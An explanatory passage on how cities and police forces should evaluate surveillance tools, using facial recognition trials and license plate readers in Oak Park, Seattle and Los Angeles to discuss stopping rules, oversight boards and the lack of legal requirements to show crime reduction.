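A pilot helps a public body decide only if some result would lead it to stop. In a railway trial, the British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The Metropolitan Police got about one correct alert for every 1,450 faces, so at that rate the first 100,000 faces at the stations should have produced about 69. A rule to stop and review after 100,000 faces without a correct alert would have halted the trial early.

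For crime outcomes, the rule should use the break-even point. The city in the earlier example could agree to keep its readers after a year only if they appear to prevent more than 5% of thefts. It should not test the results every quarter and stop at the first significant one, because four such tests would raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 13%. However, the city can apply limits on harm at any time. It might suspend alerts as soon as officers point guns at a second wrongly flagged driver.

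Many places instead rely on oversight boards, which may lack both data and power. Oak Park's committee proposed measures of success in June 2022, two months before the cameras started, but Barnhart says the village went ahead without acting on them. In May 2024, a majority of the committee recommended cancelling the contract. The next month the village renewed it for two years, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). Barnhart told Wednesday Journal (2024), a local newspaper, that the committee was "strictly a review body".

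The committee then asked the police which investigations the readers had helped. The police would not provide the data, and the committee concluded that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a meaningful role (Wednesday Journal, 2025). This was fair criticism of the police, but it did not show that the readers had failed. Two stops in the second half of 2024 had led to four arrests and the recovery of two guns, and nobody had tested whether the readers deterred crime. The readers were also cheap. At $3,000 per camera a year, the first 21 months would have cost about $42,000, or $2,500 for each correct stop of a stolen car.

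The village board ended the contract in August 2025. Wednesday Journal's *Oak Park terminates license plate reader contract* reports that the majority cited privacy, distrust of Flock and the risk that immigration authorities would use the cameras.

Inspectors general can have better access to data. The Seattle Office of Inspector General must review police use of surveillance technology every year under a city ordinance, according to its *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023). In Los Angeles, the inspector general recommended a halt to new cameras and contracts, and a standard way to record stops that begin with an alert so that the results could be analysed. The police then let their Flock contract expire and said they would sign no new ones until they had completed a full audit.

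Between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026, 284 American local governments cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse, according to Institute for Justice (2026). Most of the officials it quotes cited privacy, misuse or lost public trust. A few compared the readers with other uses of the money, including Rowan County, North Carolina, which said it had more useful things to buy. Richmond, Virginia, said the readers had become less useful because neighbouring governments had stopped using them. If so, each cancellation reduces the benefit for the governments that still use them, and an estimate of that benefit from the years when the network was growing may be too high for a city deciding now.

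The law rarely requires proof that a system reduces crime. No federal law governs how American police use plate readers. California requires agencies to publish a privacy policy and protect the data, but not to measure the effect on theft. As of June 2026, Britain had no specific legislation on police facial recognition, but the government was planning a bill to define when police may use it and to create a regulator. It also planned a public register of police AI that would list the steps each force had taken to make sure its tools were reliable. The European Union has a similar register, but Statewatch says high-risk law enforcement systems are exempt from many of its transparency requirements.

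Even a strict duty to test reliability would not cover the effect on crime, so a city that wants evidence of that effect has to require it in its own ordinance or contract.
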